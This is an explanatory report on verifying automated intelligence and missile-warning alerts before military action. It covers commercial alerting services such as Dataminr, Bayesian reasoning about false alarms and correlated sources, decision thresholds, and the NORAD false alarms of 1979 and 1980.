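# Verifying automated intelligence alerts before military or policy action: methods and limits

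## What automated alerts are and what it means to verify one

An automated alert is a message that software generates when its inputs suggest that an event has happened, or that an object is a threat or a target. Governments and armed forces receive these alerts from software that scans public posts, radar and satellite data, and intelligence databases. Ground-truthing means checking an alert against evidence from the event or place before acting on it. The term comes from remote sensing, where someone visits a site to see whether an aerial image was read correctly.

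James Neufeld reported in Stars and Stripes, a newspaper for the US military, that on 23 October 2023 AI-powered alert systems warned military and political leaders of American deaths in an attack on al-Asad base in western Iraq. US bases in Iraq and Syria were under repeated attack at the time. The US military checked and found no deaths. According to Neufeld, the check averted a possible military response to a false alarm.

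This story calls for caution because Neufeld is chief executive of Samdesk, a Canadian company that sells "ground-truthed alerting", so the anecdote also advertises his product. He doesn't name the systems that raised the alarm or the leaders who received it, or describe how the military checked it, and there seems to be no independent public account of the alert. Outside evidence does support the narrower point that the deaths never happened. The Washington Times (2023) reported a Pentagon count of 21 troops with minor injuries from the drone attacks of 17 and 18 October, all of whom returned to duty. According to 6abc's *Enemy drone that hit US base in Jordan*, the soldiers who died in Jordan in January 2024 were the first American troops to die in the line of fire since the Israel-Hamas war began. Neufeld is the only source for the claim that a military response was averted. The claim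 is not far-fetched, though, since Good Morning America quoted President Biden that same week warning Iran's supreme leader that the United States would respond if the attacks on its troops continued.

Al-Asad had already had a different kind of false alarm on or about 18 October. Garamone reports in *DOD Responds to Attacks, Continues Efforts to Deter Spread of Israel-Hamas War* that early warning systems indicated a possible threat approaching the base and personnel took shelter. No attack came, but an American civilian contractor had a cardiac episode while sheltering and died. No public evidence connects this death to the later rumour.

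### Three kinds of alert

The two alarms at al-Asad came from different machinery, and "true" means something different for each.

An event alert comes from public information such as posts, news reports, broadcasts and the signals that ships and aircraft transmit. It is true if the event happened at roughly the place and time the alert gives. The report of dead soldiers was an event alert.

A sensor warning comes from an instrument that takes physical measurements, such as a radar or an infrared satellite. It is true if the missile or drone exists. It can be false even when no one has lied or misheard, so missile-warning crews look for confirmation from two types of sensor that rely on different physical effects, a rule known as dual phenomenology.

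A proposed target comes from an intelligence database, where software or an analyst picks out a location that the record lists as, say, a barracks. There may be no event to confirm, and the proposal is true if the building is what the record says. Target validation is the check, before a strike, that a listed target still matches its record and that the law permits an attack on it. The most important record is the one in the authoritative database, the single official source from which staff build strike lists, regardless of what other systems hold. This process can fail without the software being at fault. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blamed people for the US strike on a school in Minab on 28 February 2026. It is also not always possible to find out what part software played. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an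 AI-assisted strike?* (2026) quotes a US military spokesperson as saying that the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific airstrikes.

### From data to action

An event alert goes through seven stages: collection, detection, grouping, scoring, delivery, check and action. Sensor warnings and proposed targets follow a similar route with different inputs. Errors can enter at any stage, but only the check is meant to catch them.

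Collection is the gathering of raw material. Dataminr is the American company behind an alerting service called First Alert, and its briefing for the Hawaii National Guard, *Joint Program Update*, lists its inputs as social media, news sites, blogs, the dark web, radio scanners, code repositories and machine sensors. Detection then looks for a sudden change in that stream. The system in *Real-time Event Detection on Social Data Streams* (2019) took in all of Twitter and searched, minute by minute, for clusters of names and terms that belonged to one event. Grouping connects related clusters, which this system linked into chains so that it could follow a story as the conversation changed.

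Two design choices at these early stages matter a great deal for verification. *Reuters Tracer* (2017), on a tool that the news agency Reuters built to find stories on Twitter, describes a filter that removes spam, advertisements and chit-chat before any grouping begins. The engineers tuned the filter to avoid discarding real news and accepted that some noise would get through. They preferred false alarms to misses, which are real events that the system or its checks fail to report or confirm. That preference is sensible in a newsroom, where an editor can easily discard a bad lead, but a bad lead may do more harm in a command post.

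The other choice was an assumption by Tracer's designers that when a group of people talk about the same subject at the same time, an event has probably happened. That is often right, but four hundred people repeating one mistaken post can produce much the same cluster as four hundred witnesses. Analysts call it circular reporting when one claim reaches them through several channels and they count it as several confirmations. In Stars and Stripes, Neufeld describes a similar process in which one alert sets off the next as recipients rush to warn their own networks.

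Scoring determines which clusters get attention. According to *Mining Social Media for Newsgathering* (2018), Tracer classified its clusters by topic and ranked them by newsworthiness. Newsworthiness is a poor measure of truth, because a report of dead soldiers will rank high whether or not anyone has died. Human scoring has had problems too. The Intercept (2020) found that the Dataminr staff who picked out gang-related posts for police had no formal training in identifying or verifying gang membership, and relied on their own judgment or that of colleagues who were former police officers.

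Delivery sends the result to a user. The Hawaii briefing replays First Alert's messages on the collapse of the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore on 26 March 2024. At 2:00 a.m. an "urgent" alert correctly reported a lane closure on the bridge, which would have given a commander almost no information. At 2:11 a "flash" alert reported that a container ship had struck the bridge and brought it down. By 2:45 the messages reported that at least seven construction workers were missing.

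Alerts used to arrive as emails or phone notifications, which a person had to read and pass on. They can now go through an API, which sends data directly from one program to another. Dataminr's *The Problem Wasn’t the Data. It Was the Stovepipe*, a newsletter of June 2026, describes this as removing a bottleneck, because with one person between signal and decision, "the chain is only as fast as that person." That is true, but that person is also the one most likely to check the alert by calling the base. The newsletter keeps a role for the analyst, who adds judgment to information that the commander can already see. But the check then begins after the commander has seen the claim, so it has to counter automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and neglect evidence against it.

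The check should reach a primary source, meaning a sensor, record or witness with direct access to the event, rather than a report that repeats another. Two sources are better than one if they are independent, meaning that an error in one does not make an error in the other more likely. A duty officer at al-Asad and a hospital admissions log would come close to meeting that standard. Two news sites that had read the same post would fail it, because an error in the post could mislead both. Photographs and recordings also need checking, because synthetic media (images, video, audio or text that AI has generated or altered) can pass for evidence from the scene.

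Thorough checking is slow. The Armed Conflict Location and Event Data project (ACLED) compiles a worldwide record of political violence that researchers treat as a standard. According to *LEMONADE* (2025), about 200 experts code events from news media, local partners, security agencies and social media, put them through three review stages and publish weekly. When ACLED's quality team re-examined 1,265 randomly chosen events, it found 5 with the wrong event type and 32 with missing entities; fewer than 1% of the individual labels contained errors. The team checked entries against ACLED's codebook, so the error rate measures how carefully events were coded and is weaker evidence that the underlying reports were accurate.

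"Ground truth" can mean facts confirmed at the place itself, but in machine learning it means the reference answers against which researchers mark a model. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026), which tests large language models (AI that reads and writes text) on events in Cameroon and Nigeria, uses ACLED's records as its ground truth in this second sense. A model could match those records perfectly without confirming anything at the place itself. The study also cites earlier work in which the models' outputs varied with the framing and language of the event description, so the wording of a first report can affect the alert that a model writes from it.

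### First Alert and its scale

The Pentagon's contract notice for 26 August 2026 lists a $317,806,746 award to Dataminr for "A2 Publicly Available Information Alerting" (reprinted in ClearanceJobs, *Contracts Valued at $7.5 Million and Above*). Eight companies made offers. The Air Force committed $46.5 million at the time of award, and the work runs to 25 June 2031. The solicitation calls for a product that detects emerging events, pushes out alerts in near real time and can scale to the whole department, but the passages quoted in Harper's *Pentagon awards $318M contract for Dataminr alerting services technology* (2026) set no limit on errors.

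Buying automated alerts is more an established practice than an experiment. Edwards (2020) reported an Air Force award to Dataminr of up to $258.6 million in April 2020, and HigherGov, which tracks federal contracts, lists another from June 2021 worth up to $282.5 million over five years.

Nearly all other public information about First Alert's size and quality comes from its maker, Dataminr. The company's *Autonomous Real-Time Intelligence* cites more than a million public sources, 150 languages, over 43 terabytes of data a day and more than 60 specialised language models. Intelligence Community News' *Dataminr launches First Alert Advanced* repeats the company's statement that its customers include the militaries of 18 nations, 15 of them in NATO, and over 100 government organisations in the United States. Dataminr's chief executive, Ted Bailey, told Breaking Defense (*Dataminr AI tech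 to go live on NATO Maven system*, 2026) that the new contract covers up to three million licensed users, but that is the maximum number of licences and doesn't show how many people read the alerts. He also said that NATO was putting the service inside its Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that connects command systems, and that Dataminr would eventually combine public information with data from military sensors. If it does, event alerts will be harder to distinguish from sensor warnings.

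The performance claims need more caution than the claims about size. Bailey told Breaking Defense that First Alert had reported the first strikes on Iran at 1:12 a.m. on 28 February 2026, three minutes before the official start of the operation. Even if the time is exact, it measures only speed in one case that turned out to be real, and we still don't know how many alerts in the same hours were wrong. Dataminr calls its alerts the "most accurate" available. Forrester's *Total Economic Impact*, a study that Dataminr commissioned, estimates that they reduce the time spent sifting public information by up to 70%. None of these claims includes a rate of false alarms or misses, which a person deciding whether to act would want first.

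Dataminr now sells verification as well as alerts. Its "agentic corroboration" uses AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step searches without supervision, to find supporting data in public information. In the corporate edition, according to Help Net Security's *Dataminr uses agentic AI to predict and verify security threats* (2026), the agents "verify events at machine speed" and replace "slow analyst-based event verification". Public information includes primary sources, such as a photograph from the scene or a statement by the base, but also the posts that triggered the alert and copies of them. Whether machine corroboration counts as ground-truthing depends on how well the agents distinguish primary sources from those posts and copies, and the company's product page does not explain how they do it.

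### Four questions

People say they have "verified" an alert when they have answered one of several different questions. Events around al-Asad in autumn 2023 illustrate each of these questions.

*Did it happen?* AFP's *US-led troops in Iraq reportedly targeted by suicide drone* (2023) reports that on 21 October, two days before the alert Neufeld describes, an Iraqi military source said a drone had come down inside the base. A second Iraqi source said there were two drones, one intercepted and one that crashed because of a technical fault. A statement on Telegram channels claimed the attack for a group called the Islamic Resistance in Iraq. A US defence official had seen no operational reporting that confirmed any of it. These accounts settle very little, because the first three came without evidence that an outsider could inspect, and the US official reported only a lack of confirmation.

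*Who did it?* In a later incident, reported by Reuters and carried by SABC News, two Iraqi army officials said a US air strike had destroyed a rocket launcher about seven kilometres from al-Asad. A US military official denied any strike and suggested a malfunction or misfire. A photograph of the wreck would not have settled the dispute. The explosion at al-Ahli hospital in Gaza, Neufeld's other example, raised the same problem. Alert systems picked up a real explosion along with a flood of posts blaming Israel, and confirming the explosion did not show whether Israel was responsible.

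Verifying an alert includes establishing what the detected event means. On 19 October the destroyer USS Carney shot down three cruise missiles and several drones over the Red Sea. The missiles were undoubtedly real, and the Pentagon named the Houthi forces in Yemen as the launchers. But its spokesman, quoted by Garamone, could not say for certain what the weapons had been aimed at, only that they were heading north, potentially towards Israel. The target mattered because an attack on Israel and an attack on an American warship call for different responses.

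*Is it still true?* When the Pentagon reported 21 injured, its spokesman warned in The Washington Times that the number might change, because symptoms of brain injury can appear days after a blast. Casualty figures go out of date within days, while an entry in a target database may become outdated over years without any notice. For proposed targets, this question usually matters more than the other three.

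The action determines how many of the questions need an answer. The order to take shelter at al-Asad required only a possible threat, and waiting for proof would have defeated its purpose, although the contractor's death shows that even a cautious response can do harm. A retaliatory strike for dead soldiers would have required answers to all four: whether the soldiers were dead, who killed them, whether the killing was deliberate, and whether the people at the chosen target were still the ones responsible.

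A check usually makes the event more or less probable rather than giving a plain yes or no. The resulting probability depends on the base rate and the likelihood ratio. The base rate is how often the event is real among all the cases the system examines. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the event is real than if it is not. If a witness would have confirmed the event by phone whether or not it was real, the call has a likelihood ratio of one and should not change the officer's estimate of the probability.

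## How much a confirmation is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that software watches for fatal attacks on military bases, and that an attack is real in 1 of every 1,000 cases it examines. The software raises an alert for 95% of real attacks and for 1% of cases where no attack happened, which is its false-alarm rate. Only about 8.7% of its alerts are true, even though most buyers would be satisfied with a detector this accurate.

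Suppose 100 out of 100,000 cases are real attacks, and the software catches 95 of them. It also raises an alert in 1% of the other 99,900 cases, which adds 999 false alerts. The duty officer therefore receives 1,094 alerts, of which 95 are true. The 1% is easily mistaken for the share of alerts that are false, which is 91%.

McClelland's *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance* (2011) gives a similar result for a workplace drug test. The test catches 95% of drug users and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, and 2% of employees use drugs. Of 1,000 employees, 68 test positive, and only 19 of those (28%) are users. McClelland also warns against judging a detector by its percentage of correct answers. In the bases example, software that never raised an alert would be right 99.9% of the time, while the detector that catches 95 out of 100 attacks would be right only 99.0%.

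### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. Applied to an alert, it gives one equation for a real event and one for no event, where the vertical bar means "given":

P(real | alert) = P(alert | real) × P(real) / P(alert)

P(no event | alert) = P(alert | no event) × P(no event) / P(alert)

Dividing the first equation by the second removes P(alert) and leaves a multiplication:

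odds after the alert = odds before the alert × P(alert | real) / P(alert | no event)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which here is 0.95 / 0.01 = 95. The odds of an attack are 1 to 999 before the alert and 95 to 999 after it, so the probability after the alert is 95 / (95 + 999), or 8.7%.

The CIA once tested this form of the rule on intelligence problems. Zlotnick, who took part as an analyst, describes the tests in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*. The analysts judged only the likelihood ratio of each new item, and a machine stored the odds and did the multiplying. If foreign troops moved to a border, an analyst had to decide how much more likely the move would be if war were imminent than if it were not. An answer of "twice as likely" doubled the odds of war. Critics objected that analysts would never agree on exact figures. Defenders replied that analysts disagree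 just as much when they write in words, and that numbers make the disagreement visible. Zlotnick also cited research suggesting that people are better at judging a single piece of evidence than at combining many, which is a good reason to have a machine combine them.

Now the duty officer consults a second source. It confirms 90% of real attacks and wrongly confirms an attack in 2% of cases where there is none, so its likelihood ratio is 45. If it confirms the alert, the odds of an attack rise to 95 × 45 to 999, or about 4.3 to 1, which is a probability of 81%. If it does not, the odds fall by a factor of about ten and the probability is 1%, which is still ten times the base rate.

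If a confirmed alert has an 81% chance of being true, about one in five is false. In *Biases in Evaluation of Evidence*, written for CIA analysts, Richards Heuer says that people tend to accept or reject an uncertain report completely, then forget that it was uncertain. An officer who passes on the attack as "confirmed" invites the next reader to do the same. Suppose a militia carries out 75% of real attacks. The probability that an attack occurred and that this militia was behind it is 0.81 × 0.75, or about 61%. A reader who took the attack as certain would put it at 75%.

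### When the sources share an error

The rise from 8.7% to 81% assumes that the second source's 2% error rate holds among the first system's false alarms, not only among non-events in general.

Suppose instead that the second source shares half of the first system's false alarms. If it also wrongly confirms 2% of the rest, it confirms 51% of them in total. Its likelihood ratio falls from 45 to 0.90 / 0.51, or about 1.8, and its confirmation raises the probability only from 8.7% to about 14%. Much smaller overlaps also greatly weaken the confirmation. If the two share 10% of the first system's false alarms, the probability after confirmation is 42%, and if they share 5%, it is 55%.

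Testing each source separately would not reveal the problem. The first system's false alarms make up only 1% of all non-events, so the second source could confirm half of them and still have an overall false-alarm rate of 2%. A tester would have to examine the second source's results on the cases the first system got wrong.

Four kinds of common cause matter most for alerts:

- **The same original post.** A local official who "confirms" an attack may have read about it in the post that set off the alert.
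- **The same database.** Two analysts who open one outdated entry will agree with each other about what a building is.
- **The same processing software.** Two genuine videos can support the same wrong location if one program placed them both on the map. Language models can share mistakes in a similar way.
- **The same deceiver.** A person who fakes a photograph can also pose as the witness who vouches for it.

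Counting one piece of evidence twice artificially doubles its impact on the estimate, as Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000) warn in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*. If two services relay the same post and the officer treats them as two separate alerts, he multiplies the odds by 95 twice and arrives at a probability of 90%, when the correct figure is still 8.7%. The mistake is tempting because, as *Biases in Evaluation of Evidence* points out, reports that agree inspire confidence even when they agree only because they are largely the same report.

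Adding sources of the same kind helps less than one might expect. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied sources that give numerical estimates, such as casualty counts, and found that a group of dependent sources is worth only a smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, where all the sources have errors of the same typical size and the errors of every pair have the same correlation, ρ, the average of n estimates is as precise as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, four sources are worth 1.6 independent sources, and adding more never makes the group worth more than two.

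Further agreement can even make a claim less likely to be true. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows this with a model of police line-ups. In a fair line-up, witnesses pick out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. In a biased line-up, 90% of witnesses pick the suspect whether or not he is guilty. If the suspect starts with an even chance of being guilty and 1% of line-ups are biased, no number of unanimous witnesses can bring the probability of guilt to 95%. If only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, the probability peaks at five witnesses, and ten who agree are weaker evidence than three. Witnesses in a fair line-up miss a guilty suspect so often that bias becomes the better explanation when many witnesses all pick him. The model assumes that a biased line-up affects every witness. *Too good to be true* acknowledges that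 this is a simplification, since the police may handle some witnesses properly and others badly.

The same thing happens with the alert. Suppose every further source wrongly confirms the same 10% of the first system's false alarms and otherwise performs like the second. The chance that the alert is real is then 42% after one confirmation, 43% after two, and 41% after three. About 100 false alarms remain however many sources the officer adds, while each new source fails to confirm some real attacks. A source that fails for different reasons would help far more than another of the same kind, which is why missile-warning crews pair infrared with radar.

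### Both, either, or two of three

Requiring a second source to confirm an alert means missing more real attacks, even if the two sources are perfectly independent. The first system reports 95 of every 100 real attacks, and the second source detects 90%. If the officer acts only when both agree, 85.5 of the 100 attacks get a response (0.95 × 0.90), and missed attacks nearly triple, from 5 to 14.5.

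Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar in the Second World War, treats this as a general trade-off. As Swets and colleagues explain, real events tend to produce stronger evidence than non-events, but the two overlap, so any cut-off will let through some false alarms and miss some real events. Lowering the cut-off catches more real events but also produces more false alarms. In their breast cancer illustration, a stricter cut-off finds 80% of cancers and wrongly flags 20% of healthy women, while a more lenient one finds 95% and flags 50%. The likelihood ratio of a positive result falls from 4 to 1.9, so lowering the cut-off to make an alarm more sensitive also makes each alert weaker evidence of a real event.

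Changing the rule for combining sources also trades missed attacks against false alarms, but in larger steps. The table shows the results for 100,000 cases, 100 of them real attacks, with a third source that has the same error rates as the second. The calculation treats all three sources as independent.

| Rule for acting | Real attacks caught (of 100) | False alarms | Probability that the attack is real |
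|---|---|---|---|
| First system alone | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
| Either of the first two | 99.5 | 2,977 | 3.2% |
| Both of the first two | 85.5 | 20 | 81% |
| Two of three | 98.1 | 79 | 55% |
| All three | 77 | 0.4 | 99.5% |

The "either suffices" rule misses almost no attacks but produces nearly 30 false alarms for every real one. It suits minor precautions, though people may stop responding to the alarms. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a paper on aviation warning systems, notes that frequent false alarms can lead operators to ignore the automated advice.

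"Two of three" catches more attacks and raises fewer false alarms than the first system alone, but it requires all three sources to watch all the time. An officer who phones for confirmation only after an alert can't catch the attacks that the system missed, so in practice most checking follows the "both" rule. Voting also depends on the sources making independent errors. If half of the first system's false alarms also occur in both of the other sources, the probability under "two of three" drops from 55% to 15%.

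### The threshold for acting

None of these rules is best for every purpose, because the probability that justifies an action depends on what each mistake would cost. Let C_false be the cost of acting when there was no attack, and C_miss the cost of failing to act when there was one. If the probability of an attack is p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and holding back has an expected cost of p × C_miss. The two are equal at the threshold:

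p* = C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

An officer who wants to minimize expected loss should act only when the probability that the alert is true is above p*. Doctors have used the same model to decide when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write the threshold as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the harm of treating a healthy one. Replacing B with C_miss and H with C_false gives the formula for p*.

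If acting on a false alert is as harmful as ignoring a real one, the threshold for acting is 50%, and the confirmed alert, at 81%, exceeds it. But if a retaliatory strike for an attack that never happened is 20 times as harmful as failing to respond to a real one, the threshold rises to 20/21, or about 95%, and 81% is too low. An 81% probability is enough only when wrongful action is less than about 4.3 times as harmful as a miss.

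To reach 95% with a single check, the officer would need a source with a likelihood ratio of about 210 instead of 45. If that source still confirmed 90% of real attacks, it could wrongly confirm no more than about 0.4% of false alarms. Adding a third independent source would also be enough, since agreement among all three gives 99.5%, but only 77 of every 100 real attacks would pass that test.

A precaution requires much less certainty. The unconfirmed alert, with an 8.7% chance of being correct, justifies sending people to shelter if a missed attack would do more than 10.5 times as much harm as a needless trip to the bunker.

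### The cost of waiting

Checking an alert delays the response, which matters if the attack is real. Suppose again that missing an attack and acting on a false alarm are equally harmful. Ignoring all 1,094 alerts would leave 95 real attacks unanswered, while acting on all of them immediately would mean acting on 999 false alarms. If the officer checks each alert and acts only on those the second source confirms, 9.5 real attacks go unanswered and about 20 false alarms lead to action, for a total of 29.5 errors. That is 65.5 fewer than ignoring the alerts, before counting any harm from the delay.

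Suppose delay does harm in all 95 real attacks, including those the check fails to confirm. Checking is better than ignoring the alerts as long as the delay does less than 65.5 / 95, or about 69%, as much harm as a miss. Checking a false alert may also do harm, for example because an aircraft has to leave another task to look. If checking does the same harm for all 1,094 alerts, it is better than ignoring them only while each check does less than 6% as much harm as a miss.

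When a precaution does little harm if it proves unnecessary, it can be better to act first and check afterwards. If delay does half as much harm as a missed attack, sending everyone to shelter at once is better than waiting for the second source whenever a missed attack is more than about 17 times as harmful as needless sheltering. If delay did no harm, the threshold would be about 103 times.

Waiting for more confirmation is justified when a mistaken action would do more harm. If a wrongful strike is as harmful as 20 misses, striking after a single confirmation produces a total loss of 409 units over the same alerts, more than four times the loss from ignoring them all. Waiting for a third independent source reduces the total to 26, so the extra wait is worthwhile if the whole delay does less than about 73% of the harm of a miss.

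Waiting for a check has no value, however, if its result can't change the decision. With the shared errors described earlier, a confirmation raised the probability from 8.7% to 14%. An officer whose threshold for acting is 50% would hold back at either figure.

### Where the model fails

The example assumed a known base rate, but nobody knows the base rate at the start of a crisis. With the same detector and confirmation, the probability that the alert is correct is 98% if the base rate is 1 in 100, and 30% if it is 1 in 10,000. A rate taken from a quiet year would have been far too low for the US bases in Iraq and Syria in October 2023, and nobody could have said by how much.

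Past experience is of limited help. Zlotnick observes that the situation usually changes little from one week to the next, so researchers who test a warning method on current events must wait a long time for the few surprises that matter. *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, another CIA paper, reports that the Bayesian method gave less satisfying results on the Middle East than in two other projects. Agencies could at least measure their error rates by recording predictions and checking them later. McClelland cites Dutch weather forecasters who became markedly more accurate after they saw their scores, though he concedes that weather forecasting gives much quicker and clearer feedback than intelligence work does.

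The likelihood ratio is also harder to judge in practice than in the example. Zlotnick returns to troops moving towards a border, this time after weeks of threats and propaganda. By then the only plausible alternative to invasion is heavy pressure, and a government applying such pressure would move its troops too. The ratio is therefore close to one, and the analyst learns almost nothing from what looks in hindsight like an obvious warning. Zlotnick also notes that analysts decide whether to believe a report partly by whether it fits what they already think. In 1962, analysts who thought the Soviet Union would never send missiles to Cuba had reason to doubt refugees who said they had seen them. Their initial view then counted twice, once in the starting odds and again in the weight they gave the evidence.

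Adversaries can make past error rates unreliable by changing their behavior. An opponent who learns that two sources must agree has a reason to deceive both. If it does, the errors of otherwise independent sources share a cause that no earlier test could have found. Heuer, in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, argues that the deceiver has a clear advantage and that deception seldom fails when it exploits what the target already believes. Expected events are therefore the most dangerous to confirm, because a deceiver would choose to fake what the target already considers most likely.

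The threshold formula requires measuring both errors on one scale, and people disagree about how to weigh civilian deaths against a failure to deter the next attack. A report on aviation security from CREATE (2022), a research centre at the University of Southern California, calls the acceptable trade-off between the two errors an inherently subjective value judgment. Djulbegovic and colleagues accept that this is also true in medicine and add a term for how heavily a patient weighs the harm of treatment against the harm of the disease, so two patients with identical test results can reasonably choose differently.

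The weight commanders give to each kind of error may also shift after a disaster. In May 1987 the crew of the USS Stark tracked an Iraqi jet but did not treat it as hostile, and the jet's missiles killed 37 sailors. Fourteen months later the crew of the USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 civilians. McClelland thinks the first error probably made commanders in the Gulf more willing to risk the second. Experiments show that people shift their decision thresholds when the consequences of errors change, but two incidents can't establish that this happened aboard the Vincennes.

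A rough estimate of how much worse one error is than the other can still settle a decision. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) proposes scoring detectors over a range of thresholds when nobody can name a single one, and the same approach works for an individual alert. If everyone agrees that a wrongful strike is between 5 and 50 times as bad as a missed response, the threshold for striking lies between 83% and 98%. The officer whose confirmed alert has an 81% probability of being true should not recommend the strike, wherever in that range the right threshold lies.

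## Confirming missile warnings with two kinds of sensor

In the American system, dual phenomenology pairs infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust, with radar, which tracks solid objects by the radio waves they reflect. Sunlight on a cloud can resemble exhaust in satellite data, but it gives radar nothing to track. Radar is prone to different errors. In 1960, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), echoes from the moon caused a warning radar in Greenland to signal a missile attack.

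*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), calls the pairing of two kinds of sensor a fundamental feature of the warning system and an important cross-check on ambiguous data.

### From launch to conference

The satellites detect the missile first. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains how the older American satellites work. A line of about 6,000 infrared sensors sweeps the visible face of the earth every ten seconds. The sensors record only wavelengths that water vapor and carbon dioxide absorb, so the lower atmosphere blocks most of the sunlight reflected from clouds and sea. It also hides a rocket until the rocket has climbed 10 to 15 kilometers, which takes about a minute. Computers compare each bright spot with the readings ten seconds before and after, because a missile will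 usually have moved in that time while natural glare mostly stays in place.

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. The National Security Archive puts satellite warning at 25 to 30 minutes and warning from the northern radars at about 15, so radar, the second sensor, confirms the missile roughly halfway through its flight. A missile from a submarine near the coast leaves much less time. Radar can detect it within minutes of launch, but the coastal radars of the 1960s gave only three to seven minutes' warning.

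Operators then decide what the detection means. The most detailed public rules are in a 2011 US Strategic Command instruction, which the Nautilus Institute obtained in redacted form. Hayes (2026) notes in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* that newer rules may have replaced it. The instruction divides the work into detection (picking a launch out of background noise), discrimination (deciding whether it threatens the United States or its allies) and notification (telling the command centers). According to the instruction, the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated". The commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defense command, assesses attacks on North America, and Strategic Command takes over if the responsible commander can't make the assessment.

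The instruction also rates how well each type of sensor covers a threat area, with green for 75% or more, yellow for 25% up to 75%, and red for less than 25%. A type of sensor rated green can therefore miss up to a quarter of the area. This matters because crews often dismiss an alarm when a sensor has detected nothing, which is evidence against a missile only if the missile would have crossed that sensor's view.

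The rules are looser for short-range missiles aimed at forces abroad. Flight times are so short that regional commanders have adopted "assured" warning, the instruction's term for putting speed ahead of certainty and accepting more false reports. A unit that sends a false report issues a cancellation, while failing to report a real missile counts as a "mission failure" under the instruction. That imbalance makes sense when the usual response is to take shelter or fire an interceptor.

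Neither "stereo" coverage nor "two-action release" adds a second kind of sensor to this regional system, though both safeguards are easily mistaken for one. In stereo coverage, two satellites watch the same area from different angles. This helps to locate a missile and rule out some reflections, but both satellites still rely on detecting heat. Two-action release requires an operator to take two separate steps, such as pressing the release button twice, before a warning goes out. It prevents accidental releases but does not catch false data, and a site commander may drop it in a crisis.

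Hart and Goldwater describe three levels of conference through which assessments moved upward in 1980. A missile display conference linked the duty officers at NORAD, at Strategic Air Command (which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles), and at the Pentagon's main and alternate command centers. A threat assessment conference brought in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and began steps to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would have included the president, but nobody had ever called one.

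Between January 1979 and June 1980, the duty officers held 3,703 routine display conferences and another 147 on possible threats to North America. Hart and Goldwater count only four threat assessment conferences in the same period. The filter therefore worked on a great many false indications, but there was no real attack in that period to test it.

### Two faults in American computers

On 9 November 1979 the screens at all four command posts showed a full-scale Soviet attack. NORAD launched at least ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, the false data lasted three minutes. NORAD concluded that no attack was under way eight minutes after the data first appeared.

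According to the National Security Archive, software that simulated an attack for a test of NORAD's computers somehow got into the live warning display. The Archive calls the usual explanation, that somebody loaded a training tape by mistake, a distortion. After four months of testing, Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, told the Air Force chief of staff that investigators could not reproduce the failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had been at fault.

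The error came to light because the sensors had detected no attack, though accounts differ on which sensors were checked. Forden and colleagues credit raw satellite data. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, credits calls to the radar sites and adds that low tension with Moscow had made officers skeptical from the start. Both could be right. In either case, people bypassed the warning computer and checked the sensors directly. Comparing screens between command posts would not have exposed the error, since all four showed the same false attack. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) reports that NORAD afterwards built a test facility separate from the live system.

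The next failure came from a device that turned NORAD's results into messages for the other command posts. It constantly sent test messages in the format of an attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In late May and early June 1980, it replaced some of the zeros with twos.

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and soon afterwards 200. In less than two minutes, the command had ordered its bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, reports that six minutes after the first false display, the same screen showed 2,020 missiles supposedly detected by the northern radars. It adds that the Pentagon's screen later showed 220 land-based missiles, all of which had apparently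 already landed.

Hart and Goldwater report that the duty officers disbelieved the data within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and the command posts were seeing different things. The officers could check the sensors because satellites and coastal radars sent data directly to each post as well as through NORAD. NORAD's screen stayed clear throughout because its data took another route. The second type of sensor was decisive here, and human judgment of the pattern supported it. This failure was easier to catch than November's because the false data were inconsistent.

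The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat, because the threat assessment conference had already set its launch in motion. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, by which time a land-based missile would have arrived. On 6 June, NORAD reproduced the fault while running the same configuration to find it. An automatic check installed after the first incident failed to stop the false messages, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

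Hart and Goldwater attribute the errors to a faulty integrated circuit, but Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again under test, so the diagnosis is uncertain. The repairs did not depend on it. NORAD changed the format of its test messages so that they no longer resembled an attack report, and added a display of what it was sending to others, which it previously could not see. Before June, Strategic Air Command's duty officer had orders to alert the bombers at any indication of attack. The command then told him to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data first, under most conditions.

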